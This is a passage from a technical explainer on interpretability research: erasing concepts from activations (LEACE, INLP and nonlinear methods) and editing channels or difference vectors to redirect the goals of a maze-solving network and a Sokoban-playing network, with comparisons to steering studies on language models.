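*LEACE* (2023) gives a method that avoids this waste. For categories, it proves that no linear classifier can do better than guessing if and only if the average activations are the same for every category. An equivalent condition is that no activation has any covariance with the category labels. The method, also called LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), achieves this with the smallest possible average squared change to the activations. For a single numerical variable s, its formula reduces to

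r(x) = x − c · (wᵀ(x − μ)) / (cᵀw)

where x is the list of activations, μ is their average, c contains each activation's covariance with s, and w contains the weights of the best linear prediction of s. LEACE thus subtracts from each activation the part that varies in step with the prediction. In the example with A and B, it removes one direction and keeps the other.

Redundancy doesn't increase the number of directions that LEACE removes. It removes only one direction to erase a number encoded in eleven channels, and at most two to erase the cheese's row and column together. In a test on a language model, *LEACE* removed 17 directions to erase 18 parts of speech. INLP removed 360 over 20 rounds, and a classifier could still predict the part of speech better than by guessing. An experimenter who used INLP there would easily mistake general damage from removing so many directions for evidence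 that the model needed part-of-speech information.

Linear erasure has a serious limitation for activation maps, however. Suppose a map has only three cells, and the cheese is equally likely to be in each. Its position s is −1, 0 or 1. Applying LEACE to s gives:

| Cheese | Map before | Map after |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 1, 0, 0 | ½, 0, ½ |
| Middle | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Right | 0, 0, 1 | ½, 0, ½ |

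A linear regression can no longer predict the position. But the middle cell still shows whether the cheese is in the middle, and a later layer could use this. Treating the three positions as categories would fix the problem by making all three maps the same on average. On the maze network's 16×16 grid, this would mean using 256 categories and removing up to 255 directions, which is a much larger edit.

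Linear erasure leaves nonlinear codes in place. LEACE changes nothing in the earlier example of two channels whose signs must be compared, because neither channel covaries with the cheese's position. In Ravfogel and colleagues' experiment, a small nonlinear network could still identify gender with 85.0% accuracy after INLP. The maze network's later layers are also nonlinear, so they could still use the cheese's location even if linear erasure left the network's behaviour unchanged.

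Erasure can also succeed on average but fail within groups of inputs. Suppose a channel is +1 for cheese on the left and −1 for cheese on the right in large mazes, and the reverse in small ones. Across equal numbers of large and small mazes, the channel has no covariance with the cheese's side, even though it predicts the side perfectly within each group. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) treats erasure overall and erasure within each group as separate goals. An experimenter should therefore check the result separately for different maze sizes and mouse positions.

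Recent methods try to remove nonlinear information as well. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reduces the number of dimensions in the representation and finds that the variable becomes steadily harder to recover as fewer remain. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, found that earlier nonlinear methods still left information that a suitable classifier could recover. Their method reduces a measure of nonlinear dependence in small steps and tracks how much useful information each step removes. Less useful information was lost in more capable language models, whose representations better separated the unwanted variable from other information.

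*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) sets two requirements for perfect erasure. The edited representation must be statistically independent of the variable, and the original representation must be recoverable from the edited one and the variable's true value. In the maze network, the edited activations would contain no information about the cheese's location, but together with that location they would be enough to reconstruct the original activations.

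An eraser, like a probe, should be fitted to mazes where the cheese can be anywhere. An eraser fitted to the training mazes would also remove information about the top-right corner. The mouse might then stop heading for either the cheese or the corner, and the network would seem to depend on the cheese more than it does.

*LEACE* conjectures that nobody can reliably hide a variable from all nonlinear readers without doing other damage, unless they know in detail how the data arise. Because the maze generator is fully known, researchers can do something that is rarely possible with language. They can move the cheese to a random square in the same maze, run the network on the new picture, and copy all 128 channels into the original run. Later layers then receive no information about the original location, except that it was not a wall or the mouse's own square. Copying only the 11 tracking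 channels, and then only the other 117, would show how much of the resulting change in behaviour each group can produce.

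## Moving the goal by editing one channel, several or all

Deleting a channel can show that the network needs it. Editing channels to send the mouse to a chosen square is stronger evidence that they encode the goal, because random damage would almost never produce a competent walk to that square. Redundancy makes the mouse harder to redirect, since the unedited channels still mark the old location.

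### Setting a single activation

The simplest of Mini and colleagues' edits changes one activation out of 32,768:

1. Convert the wanted square to a cell of the 16×16 grid, using the formula given earlier for lining up the grids.
2. Run the network on the current picture as far as the layer with the tracking channels.
3. Set channel 55's activation in that cell to 5.5 and let the later layers finish as usual.
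4. Repeat this after every move. The maze network has no memory, so the mouse's behaviour returns to normal as soon as the edits stop.

In a 13×13 maze, the border adds six rows, so a target in row 3, counting from zero, has s = 9 and r = ⌊6.08⌋ = 6. Row 4 also gives r = ⌊6.72⌋ = 6, so moving the target between these two rows doesn't change the edit. The maze has 97 free squares but covers only 64 cells, so some targets must share an edit.

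Real cheese raises channel 55 only from about −0.2 to 0.6, so setting it to 5.5 changes it about seven times as much. The team chose 5.5 by hand after trying a range of values in one maze.

In many of the printed examples, the mouse walks to the chosen region instead of to the real cheese. The edit works reliably for targets in the upper right and less reliably elsewhere. When a reader of the blog post asked about the largest mazes, a team member guessed, without measurements, that editing about 11 activations would send the mouse to the top-left corner half the time and to the bottom-right corner 14% of the time.

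### Scoring an edit

Mini and colleagues score each edit by its normalised path probability. The mazes have no loops, so only one direct path leads from the starting square s_0 to a target s_t. If π(a_i | s_i) is the probability that the mouse makes the right move from square s_i, the score for a path of t steps is

P = (π(a_0 | s_0) · π(a_1 | s_1) · … · π(a_(t−1) | s_(t−1)))^(1/t)

This is the geometric mean of the probabilities along the path. A mouse that makes the right move with probability 0.9 at every step scores 0.9, whether the path has 4 steps or 40.

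Suppose the mouse does exactly that except at one fork, where an edit raises the probability of the right turn from 0.1 to 0.8:

| Length of path | Chance of walking the whole path, before and after | Score, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 4 steps | 7% → 58% | 0.52 → 0.87 |
| 20 steps | 1.4% → 11% | 0.81 → 0.89 |

The edit makes the whole walk eight times as likely in both cases, but the score rises much less on the longer path. A small rise in the score can therefore reflect a large change in behaviour, and a high score doesn't mean that the mouse usually arrives.

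### One channel, seven or eleven

The team removed the cheese from 100 mazes and targeted every free square in turn. They compared three edits with each other and with placing real cheese on the target. The table gives the size of each edit as the sum of its values and as its length as a vector (the square root of the sum of squares).

| Edit | Sum | Length | Average score in 13×13 mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
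| Channel 55 set to 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 0.647 |
| Seven "effective" channels set to 2.3 | 16.1 | 6.1 | no figure printed |
| All 11 channels set to 1.0 | 11.0 | 3.3 | 0.695 |
| Real cheese on the target | – | – | higher, but no figure printed |

Mini and colleagues describe the improvement from one channel to 11 as slight, but a rise from 0.647 to 0.695 per step would make a 20-step path about four times as likely.

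The averages include squares that the mouse tends to visit even without an edit, because they are on the way to the top-right corner. Since the paper doesn't give an average for the unedited network, readers can't work out how much of the 0.647 is due to the edit. The paper does compare the two networks by the target's distance from the route to the corner, and the seven-channel edit raised the average score at every distance. With the edit, the score fell from about 0.9 for targets on the route to below 0.3 for targets about 25 steps off it.

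The edits differ in size, so the number of channels may not explain why editing 11 worked better than editing one. Mini and colleagues reply that editing more channels works better across maze sizes, even though the single-channel edit uses a larger value. This only partly answers the objection, because the single-channel edit is larger when measured by length, but the 11-channel edit is twice as large when measured by sum. If later layers simply add the channels, the sum determines the edit's effect.

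The seven-channel edit provides better evidence. It is larger than the 11-channel edit by both measures, yet it scored lower in the team's comparison across maze sizes, so spreading the edit over more channels seems to help in itself. This may be because, at least in channel 55, a value of 1.0 is much closer than 5.5 to what later layers normally receive.

Much of the apparent advantage of editing several channels together can come from the larger size of the combined edit. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, steered the small language model Qwen3-1.7B along three directions linked to philosophical vocabulary. With every direction at the same strength, steering along all three put philosophical words into 88.9% of the answers to unrelated requests, such as one for a soup recipe, while steering along one direction put them into none. But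 the three directions are nearly perpendicular, so their sum is 1.9 times as long as any one of them. When the researchers doubled the strength of the single edit to compensate, philosophical words appeared in 55.6% of the answers. Both edits also made the text very repetitive, so the percentages show how often the vocabulary appeared, not whether the answers made sense.

Researchers can also make edits equally strong in more than one way. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared alternative versions of the same edit in language models. On 304 inputs, versions of equal total length differed in their effect on the answer by an average of 0.181 logits (units of log-odds). When the researchers instead adjusted the strength until each version changed the model's whole output equally, the difference fell to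 0.021. On 24 other inputs, equalising the length separately at each word position gave the closest match.

In the maze network, one could try each edit at a range of strengths and plot the score for the target against how much the mouse's moves change on squares where the target doesn't affect the correct move. If two edits reach the same score, the one that changes those moves less is better, even if it is the larger edit.

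### Why real cheese works better

Editing the 11 channels works less well than moving the cheese. If those channels were the network's only record of where the cheese is, a good edit to them should work equally well, so Mini and colleagues suspect that the network has other cheese-seeking mechanisms.

The gap could also arise because setting one cell per channel only roughly imitates real cheese. The edit gives all 11 channels the same value, even if some of them normally mark the cheese more strongly than others. Neighbouring squares can share a cell, so the edit is the same for both, although real cheese looks slightly different on each. The edited runs also use mazes without cheese, which never occurred in training.

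*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows more generally that many kinds of edit push activations outside their natural range. This can be harmless or misleading, depending on how the rest of the network responds.

The copying test from the end of the previous section would separate the two explanations, if one run has cheese on the target and the other has none. Let E be the score after the hand-made edit, C the score after copying only the 11 tracking channels and R the score with real cheese. Then

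R − E = (R − C) + (C − E)

R − C is what the other 117 channels add, and C − E is the loss from a crude edit. For example, if E = 0.70, C = 0.72 and R = 0.80, the other 117 channels would account for four fifths of the gap between R and E. Mini and colleagues don't report C, so the contribution of those channels is unknown.

Even R − C wouldn't show how many channels the list leaves out, because one strong channel could have the same effect as 20 weak ones. R − C could also be zero when other channels carry good copies of the goal, if the 11 listed channels alone are enough to guide the mouse. Copying only the other 117 channels would detect them.

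A strong edit can also work without imitating anything the network does naturally. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) studied steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's activations to change its behaviour, in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* In two language models, vectors that worked were 77 and 26 times as long as the natural difference in activations between a prompt that demonstrated the task and one that didn't. Scaled down to the natural size, they had less than 2% of the effect of replacing the activations in all the remaining layers with those from the other prompt. Replacing the activation in just one layer did no better.

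The edit to channel 55 is milder, at seven times the natural change, but Mini and colleagues don't report whether a natural value of 0.6 would attract the mouse. Shih and colleagues also suggest a stricter test of what an edit does. They edited a stored value in another language model and then varied the next operation. The model's answer changed as it should if it were applying each operation to the new value. The equivalent in a maze is to move a wall so that the route to the target starts in a different direction. The mouse should take the new route if the edit changes where it is heading, but not if the edit only pushes it up or to the right.

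### When other channels still mark the real cheese

Removing the cheese from the test mazes reduced the variance of the scores, but it also made retargeting much easier. In an ordinary maze, the ten unedited tracking channels still mark the real cheese. Channel 55 does too, because the edit changes only the target's cell.

Suppose the 11 channels are copies, each with a value of 0.6 at the real cheese, and the mouse goes to the place with the highest total:

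| Edit | Total at the target | Total at the real cheese |
|---|---|---|
| Channel 55 set to 5.5, no cheese in the maze | 5.5 | – |
| Channel 55 set to 5.5, cheese present | 5.5 | 6.6 |
| Same, with the rest of channel 55 set to −0.2 | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| All 11 channels set to 1.0, cheese present | 11.0 | 6.6 |

In this example, the single-channel edit succeeds only without cheese. In the real network, editing channel 55 alone sometimes works even with cheese present. The team also tried the edit in the third row, and it retargeted the mouse about as well as editing the single activation did. The main side effect was that the real cheese attracted the mouse slightly less, as expected from the example.

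Tests of an edit meant for ordinary mazes should therefore include cheese. They should also vary the distance between the cheese and the target, because a false mark right next to the cheese barely conflicts with the cheese's real position.

Language models provide a more extreme case. In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) gave Llama-3.2-3B five examples of a task, such as writing words in capitals, followed by a new word. Replacing the activations at a single position with those from a different task never switched the task in any of the 28 layers, even though a probe could identify the task perfectly from the examples' activations. Replacing the layer 8 activations at every output word in the examples switched the task 94% of the time for one pair of tasks.

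The effect appeared only when nearly all the copies changed. Editing one to three positions did nothing, editing ten worked 10% of the time, and editing all of them worked about 90% of the time. But the average success rate over all 56 task pairs was only 16.7%, so editing every copy is not always enough. Cheng and Zhang attribute this to the format of the answers, because the switch worked mainly between tasks whose outputs had a similar structure.

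Copies can also be in other layers. In *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), fixing the values of 3,695 features associated with hazards in one layer of a language model changed none of its outputs. The paper suggests that the same information may be present in several layers. However, the model may not use those features, which is a possible explanation whenever a deletion has no effect. *Many Are My Names* (2026) describes a similar problem across words, where a model can recover from one word what an experimenter has removed at another. For this reason, its experiments strengthen and weaken features instead of deleting them.

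The maze network is simpler in this respect because its later layers receive everything through the 128 channels that Mini and colleagues studied. An edit to all 128 therefore can't miss a copy of the goal elsewhere.

### The cheese vector

Mini and colleagues' cheese vector is an edit of this kind, and it requires no list of tracking channels. It is the difference D, defined earlier, between the activations with and without cheese when the mouse is on its starting square. If p is the mouse's current square, the edited activations are

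Activ′(m, c, p) = Activ(m, c, p) + α · D

With α = −1, the edit subtracts the vector D. When the mouse is on its starting square, this gives exactly the activations for a maze without cheese. The team keeps using the same D after the mouse moves, so the activations may no longer match. They can differ only in cells that receive information about both the cheese and the mouse's starting or current square.

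Across 100 mazes, subtracting the vector greatly reduced the probability that the mouse would turn towards the cheese at the decision square. In all but a few mazes, the mouse often behaved just as it did when the team hid the cheese. Mini and colleagues show one exception, a 5×5 maze where the mouse is never more than a few squares from the cheese. The overlap between the mouse and the cheese could explain the difference, but the team didn't test this.

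Adding the vector has almost no effect. Grietzer's explanation is that subtraction in effect signals to later layers that there is no cheese at that place, while addition repeats information they already have. This is plausible but doesn't fit easily with the retargeting results, because the best single-channel edit uses a value nine times the natural one, even though doubling the effect of real cheese doesn't attract the mouse more strongly. A single channel may need such a large value because no other channel marks the new place. The team also tried other values of α and found no appreciable improvement.

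The vector transfers to another maze only if the cheese there is within about two squares of its position in the original maze. Two squares are a little more than one cell, so beyond that distance the subtraction mostly misses the activation that the cheese produces in the new maze. The vector therefore encodes cheese at a particular place, and subtracting it doesn't remove a general desire for cheese.

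This failure to transfer is also a useful control. Adding random numbers of similar size to the activations made the mouse's behaviour somewhat incoherent, which suggests that the cheese vector does more than disturb the network. A vector from a maze with the cheese elsewhere is a better comparison because it has a realistic size and pattern, and it had no effect in the blog post's example.

To move the goal instead of hiding it, one could subtract the vector for the old position c and add one for the new position c′:

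Activ′ = Activ(m, c, p) − D(c) + D(c′)

On the starting square, this is the same as moving the cheese in the picture. The team didn't publish such a test, though one member thought combining the cheese vector with the 11-channel edit might improve retargeting.

A reader of the post predicted that subtraction would work in any layer before the network starts planning. It works in the input image, where subtracting the cheese erases it. Repeating the experiment at each layer could therefore help locate where the cheese's position starts to influence the choice of route.

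Mini and colleagues made another difference vector by changing a maze so that a path reached the extreme top-right corner. Adding this vector drew the mouse towards the corner, but subtracting it didn't keep the mouse away. The cheese vector, by contrast, worked only when subtracted. Subtracting the cheese vector and adding the corner vector at the same time produced both effects.

### Changing the plan in the Sokoban network

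Taufeeque and colleagues edited the Sokoban network to make the player take a different action from the one the network had chosen. They tested each edit on 10,000 moves and counted a success if they could produce any of the alternative actions.

| What they edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% ± 2.1% |
| Directions from a probe for box movements | 82.5% ± 2.5% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% ± 2.1% |
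| Directions from a probe for agent movements | 20.7% ± 0.7% |
| Box- and agent-movement channels together | 88.1% ± 1.9% |
| Next-action channels at the player's square | 98.9% ± 0.4% |
| Next-action channels across the grid | 99.7% ± 0.2% |

The probe results come from an earlier paper on the same network. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, looked for the smallest change to the activations h that would raise the probe's output to a chosen level α. If p contains the probe's weights, the edited activations are

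h′ = h + (p / ‖p‖²) · max(0, α − p · h)

The edit changes each channel in proportion to its weight in the probe, whether or not the network uses that channel. In the earlier example of a cheese channel A and a wall channel B, the probe's weights were 0.42 and 0.47. Raising the probe's output by 1 would therefore raise A by 1.06 and B by 1.18. If the network uses only A to find the cheese, more than half of the edit is wasted, and the change to B may alter how the network treats the walls.

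For box movements, editing channels directly has an advantage of only 3.8 percentage points, and the two papers may not have used equally difficult levels. The advantage is much larger for agent movements, but editing the agent-movement channels still fails almost half the time. The researchers explain that these channels affect the player's move only when the player isn't pushing a box, and the test also included moves that push one. Editing them together with the box-movement channels raises the success rate by less than two percentage points over editing the box-movement channels alone.

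The probe figures are also best-case results. An edit counts as a success if it can move the box in any of the three other directions without obviously making the level unsolvable. The average success rate over all directions was lower, at 49.3% for the box probe and 7.1% for the agent probe, partly because the rest of the network still works well. It tends not to push a box against a wall if it would later have to get the box away from that wall, so an edit that calls for such a push can fail.

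Incomplete edits may also contribute. The probe edits changed only the square where the box, player or target currently was, so the activations at other squares still encoded the old plan. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues suggest that this contradiction disrupts the network. In most cases, the network also made a better plan once the researchers stopped forcing a poor one.

Edits to the next-action channels are the most reliable in the table but the least useful for changing a goal. These channels determine only one move, so an experimenter who wants the player to go somewhere has to work out the route and supply every step. If the experimenter instead edits the cheese's location in the maze network, the network does the navigation.

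### Choosing an edit

Editing a single channel is the right way to find out what that channel does. Researchers should compare the edit's effect with that of the same edit to other channels, over a range of strengths that includes the channel's natural value. If the edit doesn't move the goal, the channel may still matter, because the unedited channels may be outweighing it.

Editing all the known tracking channels is better than editing only some of them when the aim is to send the mouse somewhere new. The edit should remove each channel's mark at the old position and add one at the new position. Copying the maps from a run with the cheese at the target does both and gives each channel its natural strength. If the mouse still heads for the real cheese, the list of channels is probably incomplete or the copied maps are too weak to influence its choice.

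A difference vector is preferable when there is no reliable list of goal channels but it is easy to make pairs of pictures that differ only in the goal. It is the best-supported way to make the mouse ignore cheese. However, the experimenter has to recompute it whenever the cheese is more than about two squares from its position in the original pair, and it doesn't identify the channels responsible. Where possible, the results should appear next to those from moving or removing the cheese in the picture itself, which show how much the network's behaviour can change without editing its activations.
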